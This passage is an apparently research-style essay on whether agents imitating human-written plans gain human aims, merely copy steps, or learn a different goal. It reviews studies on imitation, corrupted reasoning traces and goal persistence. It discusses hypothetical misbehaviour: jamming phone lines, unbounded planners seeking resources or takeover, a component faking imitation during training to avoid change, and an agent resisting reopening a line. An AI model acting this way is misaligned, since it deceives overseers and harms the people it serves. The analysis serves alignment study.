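People bring many of the same concerns to very different tasks, so a model might predict their plans most economically by learning those concerns once. Prediction and compression are closely related. A model $M$ that gives a plan the probability $P_M$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 P_M$ bits, and a full description of the data also has to include the model itself, of length $\ell(M)$:

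$$\text{total length} = \ell(M) - \sum_i \log_2 P_M(\text{plan}_i)$$

Suppose the data cover 1,000 kinds of task. A model with a separate 200-bit set of rules for each kind would take 200,000 bits. A general account of what people want might take 20,000 bits and reduce the rules for each kind to 50 bits, for a total of 70,000. If both models predict the plans equally well, the one that includes human wants is much shorter. Neural networks tend only loosely toward short descriptions, but that tendency still favours the model with human wants in it.

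A preference for simple explanations may not be enough to single out the right goal, since Armstrong and Mindermann found that some of the shortest accounts of a person's behaviour contain no human goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that an observer can identify a fully rational person's goal by setting that person a suitable series of tasks, but a model that learns from a fixed collection of plans can't set anyone tasks.

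An AI could also know what people want without wanting it itself, just as a fraudster can understand a victim's wishes without sharing them. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, offers an answer. An AI that serves someone normally needs both a representation of that person's values and something that makes it act on them, and the second part is very difficult to build. If a model of the person chooses the AI's actions, the second part is unnecessary, because the model acts on the person's values as the person would. The extreme case is a scan of someone's brain that runs as a program. The copy would care about roughly what the original cared about, although nobody had written those values down.

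Wyeth himself suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. One reason is that predicting a person is harder than being one. A person only has to act, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each possible action was, which can take statistics from many simulated runs. Training may therefore favour something more capable than the person it predicts. Wyeth uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of an alien actress, who plays the part well but may not do what the person would in a new situation. To make prediction easier, Wyeth would give the model recordings of the person's brain activity. He would also start from an untrained network. Developers who fine-tune a language model on written plans don't use such recordings, and they start from a network that is already trained.

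Wyeth also claims only that an AI could share the values of one particular person, but plans written by thousands of people don't describe any one person. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable language model has to predict a world with people in it, not just one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. If so, the model represents many people's goals as facts about the world, and the prompt determines whose goals shape the next step. For example, a prompt that suggests a careless manager would produce a careless manager's plan.

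A further difficulty is that people often write plans for somebody else. A consultant's plan for online booking records what the clinic wants, while the consultant may mainly want to be hired again. Presumably few of the annotators who made AndroidControl needed the alarms they set. The common practice behind such plans is to serve whatever goal the client sets, within limits that professionals observe for every client. Compression is therefore a better reason to expect a model to work faithfully on assigned goals, and to follow some human norms, than to expect it to have human standing aims. If a manager's real aim were to discourage patients from calling, a model that had learned this practice might well help.

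### What human plans leave out

No ordinary plan for getting patients to book online includes jamming the phone line so that callers give up. A model that closely imitates human plans would almost never take that step, just as it would almost never lie to patients if the managers it imitates never do. When it needed a new solution, it would look for one among the methods people use.

Byrnes comes closest to defending this view. He largely accepts that an AI trained almost entirely by imitating human text, with only a trace of reinforcement learning, would plan ahead only where both the means and the ends were typical of people, which excludes launching a coup against humanity. But he doubts that such training could produce an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Cohen and Hutter similarly distinguish the planning that people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, from planning that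 would use every resource in reach. Only the first kind helps a model predict people. Both arguments are about imitating human behaviour in general, so applying them to collections of written plans is an inference.

This argument is weakened by the fact that people leave steps out for different reasons. They may leave out a step because they would never consider it, because they can't carry it out, or because they would rather not put it in writing. A manager who reduced the number of calls by making callers wait longer would be unlikely to list that step in a written plan. The training data would then show calls falling with no recorded cause, and the model would learn nothing from it about whether the method was acceptable. Pre-training data also includes thrillers and histories of fraud, so a model may have learned a trick from them even if it never appeared in a clinic plan.

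Imitation also omits good ideas. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, changed the course of a game with a move that Leike and colleagues say no human would have recommended. A model that only imitated strong players would have left that move out for the same reason the clinic agent leaves out jamming the phones. Leike and colleagues inferred that imitation is limited to roughly human ability. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. It may also do worse, because the record often shows little of the thinking behind a step. A plan might have depended on an analogy with an unrelated problem that the planner never mentioned. For these reasons, Leike and colleagues expected other methods to outperform imitation in the longer term, though they thought imitators could be useful as research assistants.

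Decomposition can partly overcome the limit that imitating humans places on a model's ability. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, an expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. A model that has learned to split questions this way can run many copies of itself on the parts. Each step is within human ability, but together the copies can do more than one person could in the same time. Leike and colleagues suggest that if the expert's reasoning is aligned with the user, one could hope that the faster version is too.

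Hubinger and colleagues give a reason for that hope to fade as the results become less human. A model that predicts text also has to infer who is writing it. Suppose it starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the author is a powerful AI, and the prompt calls for a result that people would produce one time in a million and a powerful AI almost every time. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 1{,}000$$

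The model would then continue the text as it predicts an AI would, and that AI might not have human goals. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prompting a pure predictor cannot safely produce anything that no conceivable human society could produce.

Chaining many runs together makes matters worse, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is evidence of an AI author. Training on AI-written text also makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, which is a problem for the many collections of plans that other models wrote. This analysis assumes that the model is still a predictor after fine-tuning, which may not be true. If it is still a predictor, imitation links it to human goals most strongly on tasks that people could have done themselves.

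### Learning human aims first

A model that learns to carry out long tasks from human plans might acquire the skill and the human aims together. Once it predicts the plans well, further training changes it little. A language model computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives probability $p$ to the word that comes next in the human plan, training pushes that word's score up with strength $1 - p$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. So if a model already plans as people do, training would put very little pressure on it to develop some other objective.

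This argument is an inference, and nobody seems to have defended it in print for imitation training. The nearest published claim is Byrnes's, about reinforcement learning agents. He thinks their learning is "finders keepers", meaning that if several goals explain the rewards so far equally well, the agent tends to keep the one it finds first. But he also thinks safety plans that depend on which concepts an AI learns in which order involve a lot of armchair speculation, and he would prefer to intervene directly on the AI's motivations.

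By the same reasoning, training would preserve whatever the model learns first, whether or not it is human-like. An agent that started with the aim of emptying the phone line would also predict the clinic plans well, so training would barely change it. A model seems more likely to start by learning which step follows which than by learning an aim, since it can learn the order from two or three neighbouring steps, while an aim shows only across a whole plan. Most models are also trained on curated task decompositions only after pre-training on text by people with every kind of aim. If what a model learns early persists, pre-training probably did more than the plans to determine what it pursues.

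## Reasons to expect only copied steps, or a different goal

An agent that moves a clinic's booking online may not need an aim of its own, because the user has already given the goal in the prompt. It needs only a rule that takes the goal and the history so far and returns a likely next step. The main argument for the step-copying view is the simplicity of such a rule. The main argument for the different-goal view also rests on simplicity, because learning to plan may be the simplest way to predict plans, and a learned planner may lack the limits that people have.

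### The goal as an input

If the clinic replaced "move our booking online" with "go back to phone booking", the same rule would return steps towards that instead. Such a model could serve assigned goals very well without having any standing goals of its own.

Cohen and Hutter use a similar point against the claim that any model able to simulate human planning contains a planner that could seize control for its own ends. A planning routine needs three inputs: a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. In an imitator, the useful inputs are those that help predict a person. Cohen and Hutter add that the routine's plans have no effect until something carries them out. That is less reassuring for an agent, because its harness does carry out the steps, but the routine still needs a goal as input.

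Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something close to this rule inside the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Each of their 253 prompts listed two to four small jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found an encoding of the next job in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text. They could usually translate this encoding into plain English before the model began writing the code for the job. The encoding seems to represent the job rather than the specific words to write, because when they copied it from a Python program into a C++ one, the model did the same job in C++ in up to 96 per cent of cases.

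The model does not seem to carry this encoding forward as it writes. It has only 64 layers, and each transfer of information to a later word uses one up. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the goal in the prompt, compares it with the work done so far and picks what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt in the middle of a job, the model switched to a different job.

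A model that rereads its goal at every step can still have an overarching objective, because a goal it looks up can persist as well as one it remembers. But an overarching objective also has to persist when a step is blocked, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of this size do not robustly keep to a sub-goal when they meet an obstacle. Rereading combined with this weak persistence fits fairly well with the view that the models only copy steps, although larger models may do better.

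### A goal that training never teaches the model to use

Putting the goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model learns to use it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, trained models on a simple puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the links, and has to write out the path that ends at the goal.

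Only the first move requires the model to consider the goal. After that, each point has a single onward link, so the model can predict the next point by following that link. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes this shortcut as learning superficial facts about individual links without learning the structure of the graph. Once a model has the shortcut, it learns nothing more about the goal from the later moves, and the first move alone may be too little to learn from.

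Suppose there are five paths of ten moves each. A model that guesses the first move and then follows links predicts 92 per cent of the recorded moves correctly on average, but reaches the goal only 20 per cent of the time. A clinic plan can have the same structure. Once a manager has chosen the booking software, signing the contract, transferring the records and training the staff follow in much the same way whatever the plan's purpose. A model could predict nearly all of the steps and still get the choice of software wrong, which was the only step that depended on that purpose.

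Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier correct moves during training, so that the model could not simply follow links. This did not work consistently, but some models learned the first move, which they had previously failed to learn. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead inserts a later point on the path into the training text as a subgoal. A human-written decomposition that names a milestone before the steps towards it is similar, so written subgoals may make this failure less likely.

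The puzzle shows that a model can predict next steps well while ignoring the goal, but not how often this happens with real plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the problem extends to more complex planning, but they designed their puzzle so that only one move depends on the goal, whereas many of a clinic manager's choices do.

### What the writer leaves off the page

People's plans often leave out the reasons for their steps. Yudkowsky (2022) made a broader version of this point about all human writing in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In the edited version that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2025, it reads "Words only trace our real thoughts." Most human thinking is never exposed for a model to imitate, and no dataset can contain it.

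Yudkowsky thinks it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words. This conclusion is about ability, so using the same premise to argue that models copy steps without aims extends his argument. He makes an exception for a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", which he says would no longer really work as imitated human thought. So the same passage supports the step-copying view for weaker models and something closer to the different-goal view for stronger ones. Today's most capable agents don't settle whether he was right about ability, because their developers also train them with rewards.

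Byrnes (2026) makes a narrower claim, that imitation does not copy the way people learn. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) asked whether imitation on long tasks could copy the process, including human social instincts, by which people invent things. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month. He argued that a model given the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but not a general process of learning that it could apply to a new subject. He still credits language models with deep and wide understanding, so he is not claiming that they copy only surface patterns.

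### Why predicting plans may require aims

The usual reply to the step-copying view is that a model can't predict varied plans well without inferring something about what their writers want. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a simple version of this idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

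The network itself had no consistent beliefs. Its articles were split about evenly among the three types of author, and Andreas concludes that it could act like an agent of any of these types but was not one. This fits the view of Hubinger and colleagues that the prompt determines whose goals a language model acts on. The persona selection model applies this idea to AI assistants.

Andreas's authors had beliefs but no plans, so Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues' (2025) *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* is closer to the case of task decompositions. The researchers trained networks to predict the actions of experts who visited coloured locations in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. The training data did not include the order or the current destination. In the grid world, the researchers could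 still read the current destination from the network's internal activity, with growing confidence as the expert moved. In both environments, they could make the network head for a chosen location by adjusting its middle layers. By switching these adjustments on in the right order, they made it complete routes that were longer than any in its training data and visited the locations in new orders.

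This is good evidence that predicting single actions can teach a network reusable subgoals. It is weaker evidence for an overarching objective, because the researchers supplied the order of the subgoals in this test. Without that help, the system needed reinforcement learning to find orders that earned a reward.

A model trained to predict the next word can also learn to take into account what comes later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that it is easier to predict a chess player's next move after working out where the game is heading. Training also adjusts the computation at each word partly to help predict later words. It therefore looks wrong to say that a model copies steps by learning only which phrases follow which. A more modest version of the step-copying view could still be true, in which the model works out what the writer was trying to do, uses that to choose the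 next step, and has no aim beyond the one it finds in the text.

### A planner without human limits

If a model learns to infer aims, it might also learn the process that turns aims into steps. Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that this could be dangerous. A flexible network that is biased towards simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, including planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the network might plan towards something people don't want, and it would then probably seek resources or influence as a means to that end.

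Krueger's example is a person who plans only so far ahead, or who stops wanting more once things are good enough, and an imitator that learns the planning without the limit. Suppose a clinic manager compares options by their benefits $b_t$ over the next $H$ months, minus an initial cost $c$:

$$V_H = \sum_{t=1}^{H} b_t - c$$

Ordinary booking software costs nothing up front and brings in 10 a month. A deal that forces every clinic in town onto one system costs 100 up front and brings in 15 a month. Over 12 months the software is worth 120 and the deal 80, so a manager who plans 12 months ahead chooses the software. Over ten years the deal is worth 1,700 and the software 1,200, so an imitator that plans much further ahead would choose the deal. If every option in the training plans paid off within a year, the manager and the imitator would have made the same choices throughout training. A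 planner with no time limit might also be simpler to learn.

Cohen and Hutter have two main replies. First, a single model has to explain all the training data, and one that acted like a person in most contexts but like a perfect optimiser in a few special ones would be a cumbersome explanation. Second, human effort is easy to tell from unlimited optimisation. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper and build ever smaller computer chips, but nobody takes over the world first to make sure of the result. Cohen and Hutter also reject the idea that a network might settle on an explanation merely because it resembles the right one, since training would reward the small change needed to correct it.

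A commenter had already given Krueger a version of the second reply, arguing that a predictor would immediately rule out planners that take over the world because the people it observes never do. Krueger called this a very good argument but had not decided how conclusive it was. He was thinking of a neural network that learns through a series of sudden insights. It might discover planning first and add the human limits and shortcuts only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

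A few plans can provide strong evidence against an unlimited planner if they include choices that such a planner would rarely make. If it would turn down the town-wide deal 1 per cent of the time, three plans in which a manager turned it down would reduce its odds, relative to a planner that always turns it down, by a factor of about a million. But situations that rarely arise add almost nothing to the imitation loss, so a developer could finish training before the network had learned the limits that apply in them. Krueger's dangerous period might then continue after release.

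The commenter also conceded that human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal could remain plausible after many observations. This matters more for the clinic than world takeover does, because an agent whose goal is an empty phone line does not need superhuman foresight. Cohen and Hutter's replies are strong against catastrophe but barely address this milder possibility, because steps alone do not identify a goal. Krueger was very uncertain how much the problem matters. He allowed that errors in imitation might be harmless, and that developers could deliberately choose models that are less likely to learn planning.

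A model could also deliberately hide a different goal. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument, adapted from Hubinger and others, in which a component with its own goal imitates people during training to avoid being changed. They doubt that a component which exists only to improve predictions would come to believe that its choices have effects after training. They also expect training to remove such a component, because if all it does is approve the output of the part that imitates people, one that always approves could replace it. They do not consider this conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. Their point about beliefs seems weaker for language models, which are trained on many descriptions of how developers train and release them.

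### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the assumption that a model trained on human text must resemble its authors. He argues, as Wyeth does, that predicting a person can be harder than being one. For example, some web pages list hashes, which are scrambled versions of text that are easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse, each followed by the original text. Anyone can write such a list, but predicting the text from the hash requires reversing it. Predicting human errors can also be harder than making them. To predict that a manager will forget the patients who have no email address, a model may need to keep track of those patients itself.

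Yudkowsky concludes from this that it would be surprising if these systems ended up thinking like people. His examples support a narrower claim, that predicting human text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. A reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that it shows that the training task is prediction, while its title is about what the trained model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses a theory from neuroscience to draw the same distinction. According to the theory, brains also organise themselves by predicting what they will sense next, yet people still have goals.

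Byrnes, who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about future AI, rejects the argument as applied to models that get their abilities from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he notes that pre-training turns observing what a person wrote directly into a tendency to write the same thing. A person who watches somebody queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. A language model needs no such desire to imitate. Byrnes thinks that human-like desires and habits "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour. He cautions that models do not always generalise as people would, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw data.

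Yudkowsky's argument weakens one inference behind the anchoring view, that a model with human-like plans produces them in a human-like way. But it gives no reason to expect any particular goal in place of a human-like one. A model much better than people at predicting plans could still have no standing aim, which is what the step-copying view predicts.

### Four cases at the clinic

The three views are easier to tell apart when the clinic's plan stops working as its author expected. In the table, we assume the agent's goal under the different-goal view is an empty phone line.

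| Case | Anchoring view | Step-copying view | Different-goal view | Views that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls fall below the threshold because the phone line is broken | Gets the line repaired and keeps it open | Closes the line, as plans usually do at the threshold | Leaves the fault alone and closes the line | Step-copying and different-goal |
| The booking software cannot import the patient records | Finds another product or another way to enter the records | Retries, or continues as if the import had worked | Finds another way to get patients off the phone | Anchoring and different-goal, unless the workaround leaves some patients out |
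| Calls fall below the threshold in week one, but the plan says to run both systems for a month | Keeps the line open while some patients still need it | Follows whichever instruction is more usual or more prominent | Closes the line | Step-copying agrees with one of the others, depending on the wording |
| All five steps are complete, but some patients still cannot book | Keeps working until they can | Writes a closing report and stops | Stops, but resists any proposal to reopen the line | Step-copying and different-goal, until somebody proposes reopening it |

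Running both the broken-line test and the blocked-import test could in principle tell all three views apart, because the first distinguishes the anchoring view from the others and the second does the same for the step-copying view. Rewording the conflicting instructions would also help, because an agent with a stable objective should make the same choice with either wording.

The step-copying predictions depend on what the training plans contained. If many of them included a check for faults before closing a phone line, a model with no objective would also run the check and repair the line. The anchoring predictions depend on the model having learned from conscientious managers. A model that had learned from managers under pressure to meet a target might close the broken line for the same reasons they would.

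## Testing whether the model uses what the plan says

Human plans can give a model its aims only if the model learns something from their content. Researchers can test for this by corrupting the plans in the training data until they are meaningless. If the model still learns to do long tasks just as well, its competence does not come from the plans' content. The anchoring view then loses its main support for that model, because it assumes that models acquire human goals along with that competence. If the model does worse with meaningless plans, it uses the content of plans, though not necessarily their purpose.

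### How the test works

The experiment needs several copies of one model, all trained on the same problems and final answers. Only the intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace, differ between copies. One copy gets correct steps. Another gets swapped steps, which are well formed but belong to a different problem. A third gets shuffled steps, with the right words in random order, and a fourth gets no steps at all.

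The copy without steps matters because written steps can help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each word, so writing more words before the answer gives it more computation. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, describe earlier experiments in which even meaningless filler words improved answers on some tasks. If $A$ is the share of test problems that a copy solves, the gain from correct steps has two parts:

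$$A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{swapped}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{swapped}})$$

The first bracket is the gain from having any plan-like text, and the second is the gain from text that fits the problem.

### Swapped steps in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using 500,000 mazes for each network. The intermediate steps in the training data were a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program could check every line.

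On new mazes of the same kind, the network trained on answers alone solved 10.0 per cent, the one trained with correct steps solved 79.9 per cent, and the one trained with swapped steps solved 83.3 per cent. The swapped-step network never wrote a valid search record for the maze it was solving. On a second kind of maze, which could contain loops, the swapped-step network solved 89.1 per cent and the correct-step network solved 56.2 per cent. Swapped steps also gave the better result when the researchers repeated this comparison from a different random starting point.

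Accuracy fell when only some of the training mazes had swapped steps, then recovered as the share approached 100 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent steps matter more than correct ones. This fits the step-copying view, since a network can evidently learn to write planning steps and still find the path without using them.

Valmeekam and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been pre-trained on ordinary text. On one unfamiliar kind of maze, it solved 78.2 per cent after training on answers alone, 76.6 per cent with swapped steps and 99.3 per cent with correct steps. Since answers alone worked about as well as swapped steps, the swapped steps seem to have contributed nothing. The researchers still consider this largely consistent with their main result, because the model trained on swapped steps did far better than it had before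 fine-tuning. Developers usually build agents from pre-trained models, so this smaller experiment may be the better guide to such agents.

### Correct steps on deeper problems

Puduppully and colleagues ran the test on artificial word problems in school mathematics. In one problem, the task is to calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about the manatees there and the organs in each manatee. Each step calculates one quantity, and a program checks that the step uses the right inputs. The networks were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and then tested on problems with up to 23.

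The network with correct steps solved 98.8 per cent of the 15-operation problems and 58.0 per cent of the 23-operation ones. The network with swapped steps solved 19.9 and 17.4 per cent, slightly fewer than the one trained on answers alone. Always answering zero would have scored about 15 per cent.

Jumbling the first tenth of the sentences did not reduce accuracy on 23-operation problems, which was 60.1 per cent, although the network never wrote a fully valid trace. But the jumbled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the remaining sentences were intact. Accuracy on 15-operation problems fell to 74.9 per cent when the first 30 per cent of the sentences were jumbled, and to 4.8 per cent when all of them were.

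Even the network trained only on correct steps sometimes gave a correct answer with an invalid trace. This happened for 0.5 per cent of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6 per cent at 23. Nearly half of those invalid traces reached the right answer by luck, because the network used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value or later multiplied its mistake by zero. In about half, a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. A good result on an unusually long task is therefore weaker evidence that the model followed a sound plan.

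Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a goal selects the steps. Networks trained on these problems write almost no unnecessary steps, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But the training questions always asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations. Puduppully and colleagues kept the problems and asked for a different quantity. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Most of these steps led towards the quantity that the original question had asked for. A clinic agent with this habit, asked only to choose booking software, might also start transferring the records. Still, about 90 per cent of the correct solutions had no unnecessary steps, so the question mostly controlled what the network wrote.

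### How both findings can hold

The two papers' results, in per cent, are easier to compare after splitting the gain into its two parts:

| Test | No steps | Swapped | Correct | Gain from any steps | Gain from fitting steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, familiar kind, trained from scratch | 10.0 | 83.3 | 79.9 | +73.3 | −3.4 |
| Mazes, unfamiliar kind, pre-trained Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.6 | 99.3 | −1.6 | +22.7 |
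| Mathematics, 1 to 15 operations | 87.6 | 81.7 | 100.0 | −5.9 | +18.3 |
| Mathematics, 15 operations | 24.7 | 19.9 | 98.8 | −4.8 | +78.9 |
| Mathematics, 23 operations | 17.7 | 17.4 | 58.0 | −0.3 | +40.6 |

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder mathematics problems needed longer chains of calculation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a few dependent calculations before writing down a result. The swapped-step network solved almost every problem with up to four operations, presumably using its layers alone, but only 30 per cent of those with eleven. Problems too long for the layers alone require written results that the network can build on, and results from another problem are useless for this. The form of the answer may also matter, because the network can work out a maze path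 as it writes each move, while the mathematics answer is a single number.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only with correct steps, so the maze experiments do not show that meaningless steps are enough for deep problems. In those tests, accuracy fell from 67.8 per cent on familiar lengths to 16.2 per cent on the longest, and the share of correct paths with a valid search record fell from 87.9 per cent to 51.8 per cent. This resembles the mathematics result.

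It is unclear why swapped steps helped so much in the mazes when the networks started from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, whether or not people can interpret it. Moving a clinic's booking online is probably more like a deep mathematics problem, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If so, an agent that does such jobs well has probably learned from the content of its training plans.

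### Who writes the plans

Useful content can come from models as well as people. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions written either by people or by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29 per cent after training on human solutions, 38 per cent after training on model-written solutions with correct answers, and 40 per cent after training on model-written solutions with wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39, 58 and 59 per cent, respectively.

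Chandra and colleagues examined ten of the wrong solutions by hand and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. Gemma-2-2B scored 8 per cent on harder problems after training on solutions that the larger model made completely flawed on purpose, compared with 17 per cent after training on human solutions. Correct answers mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach an exact target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36 per cent there after training on model-written solutions with correct answers, and 16 per cent after training on those with wrong answers.

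Chandra and colleagues think that student models learn better from model-written solutions because these are closer to what the students would have written. In support, they found that having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions raised Gemma-2-9B's score on the harder problems from 30 to 37 per cent. A paraphrase can keep the human decomposition while changing the wording, so the best training text for a model may still contain a person's plan. The scores are the highest reached at any point in training, which makes small differences less reliable. No student model had more than 9 billion parameters.

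The text that trains a model best may also be hard for people to check. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. Training on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 gave the best results for three of the four. But 100 people who rated four kinds of reasoning, including summaries of R1's, found R1's own reasoning the hardest to follow.

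In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept the recorded actions of web agents but replaced the reasoning. The original reasoning is labelled "expert" in their training data, although they say a different model wrote it. For each step, they gave Qwen3-8B the goal, the history, the web page and the recorded action, and asked it to write a reason for that action. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own reasons and the recorded actions. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks, the model succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. Training on randomly chosen steps with the original reasoning barely changed this, while training on the same kind of steps with the model's own reasoning raised it to 18.2 per cent. When they chose the steps with their selection method, the model succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time with the original reasoning and 21.2 per cent with its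 own.

Reasons produced this way are guesses made after the fact. Suppose a manager kept the phone line open to serve patients without internet access, but the model generated "to avoid complaints" as the reason. Fine-tuning would then teach the manager's action along with a reason the manager never had.

Rewarding a model for correct answers also produces plans that no person wrote, and it can make their steps less valid. In one of the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues found that this training raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct paths with a valid search record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Other models may then learn from steps like these.

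Most of the agent datasets Song and colleagues combined were also model-written, so current agent training probably relies less on human-written plans than the anchoring view assumes. People still supply many of the tasks, some of the actions and the pre-training text. Model-written plans may also carry hidden traits of the model that wrote them. None of these papers measures how much human-written planning goes into the leading commercial models. Anyone judging a particular model would need to ask its developer who wrote the plans.

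### Thought Cloning and its "human" thoughts

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) proposes training agents on recordings of people thinking aloud while they act, such as narrated videos of computer games. One part of the agent predicts the next thought, and another chooses an action in light of that thought.

Hu and Clune used computer-generated thoughts in their experiment, not human-written ones. A hand-coded program solved a million tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms in which an agent has to find and move objects. Fixed rules translated the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". Hu and Clune added some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

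Their agent learned faster than one trained only to copy actions, and its final success rate was higher by a statistically significant margin over five training runs. The advantage grew as the tasks became less like the training data. Their agent also beat one of almost identical design that was not trained to imitate thoughts, so its larger size does not explain the gain. They did not train an agent on swapped thoughts, which would have separated the effect of the thoughts' content from that of their form. However, when they fed the solver's thoughts to the trained agent, it completed a median of 96 per cent of the tasks even in the least familiar environments. This is good evidence that the content of the thoughts controlled the agent's actions.

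In *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023) report a rare test that uses step instructions written by people. They trained a network to predict both these instructions and the next action in a crafting game. With 1,100 demonstrations, this raised success on three-step tasks from 58 to 76 per cent but did not help on five-step tasks, of which the training data contained only one. Across all tasks, success rose from 70.1 to 74.8 per cent. A network that predicted future actions instead of instructions reached 73.0 per cent, so most of the small overall gain may have come from predicting further ahead rather than from the instructions themselves.

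### Running the check on plans with purposes

To check whether an agent uses what its plans say, a developer would fine-tune copies of one model on the original plans, on plans swapped between tasks of similar length, on shuffled plans and on actions alone. Each version needs several training runs, because two networks that Puduppully and colleagues trained the same way differed by ten points on the hardest problems. The test tasks should include longer chains of dependent steps than any in the training data. The developer should also edit the agent's plan partway through a task and see whether its actions change, much as Hu and Clune did with the solver's thoughts.

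If the original and swapped plans give equal results at every length, the content of the plans did not improve the agent's ability. Any human goals the agent has then probably came from elsewhere, such as pre-training, although the plans could in principle have changed its aims without changing its scores.

A clear advantage for the original plans would be harder to interpret, because mathematics problems and mazes are not plans with purposes. Their goal is in the prompt, and no step in them could deceive or harm anyone. To calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh, a network needs the right number of manatees but not a reason for counting them. A clinic agent could likewise rely on every line of a manager's plan for details such as which software can import the records, without learning anything about why patients need to book.

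A test more relevant to the dispute would keep the steps the same and change only the stated reasons, such as "so that patients without internet can still call". The developer would then compare how the agents act when the phone line breaks or the import fails. None of these experiments included this comparison.

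## Testing whether one objective persists through a long task

An agent may learn a lot from the plans it was trained on and still abandon its goal halfway through a task. Researchers test for this by giving an agent a goal and checking whether it keeps working towards it. Most of these tests assign the goal in the prompt and use finished models, which were trained with a mix of human text, model-written text and reward. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of imitating human-written plans.

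### Separating effort from ability

A clinic agent that leaves some patients unable to book may be unable to help them, or it may be able to and not do it. Success rates don't distinguish the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities should allow:

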